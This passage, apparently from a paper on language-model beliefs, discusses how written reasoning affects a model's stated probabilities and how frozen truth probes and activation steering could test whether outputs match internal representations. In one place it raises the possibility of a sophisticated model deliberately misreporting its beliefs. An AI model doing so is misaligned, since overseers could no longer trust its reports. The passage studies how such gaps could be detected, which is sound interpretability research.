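Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's stated probability depends on the reasoning it writes first. For 30 cases in each area, they had two models write five pieces of reasoning without giving a number, then asked for the probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in answers for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This suggests that the reasoning changed the answer rather than only describing one the model already had, although answers that followed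 different reasoning about the same case still tended to agree.

This doesn't make the answers associative. Someone who concludes only when asked that the car probably has a faulty gearbox is still using the warning light and the noise as premises. In Mandelbaum's terms, written reasoning is evidence of how a model gets from one thought to another, but it may be little evidence of how the model's stored information was structured. The text also might not reflect how the model reached its answer. Yamin and colleagues point out that tests of outputs alone can't rule out a sophisticated model deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

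Reading the activations can help with both problems. In the gearbox example, a researcher could apply a frozen truth probe to "The gearbox is faulty" after each piece of evidence, before the model generates any text. If the probe is calibrated and the model has updated, the score should go from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8. If the score changes only after the model writes out the calculation, the written steps probably produced the update. If the score reaches 0.8 while the probability in the model's output is 0.2, the output may not reflect what the model represents internally.

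Probe scores are also uncertain, however. For example, adding premises changed the scores even when the added text was irrelevant. A disagreement between the probe and the model's answer is therefore only a reason to investigate. The researcher could change the activations along the truth direction and check whether the model's stated probability and its decision about buying the car both change. If neither does, the probe has probably found information that the model wasn't using.
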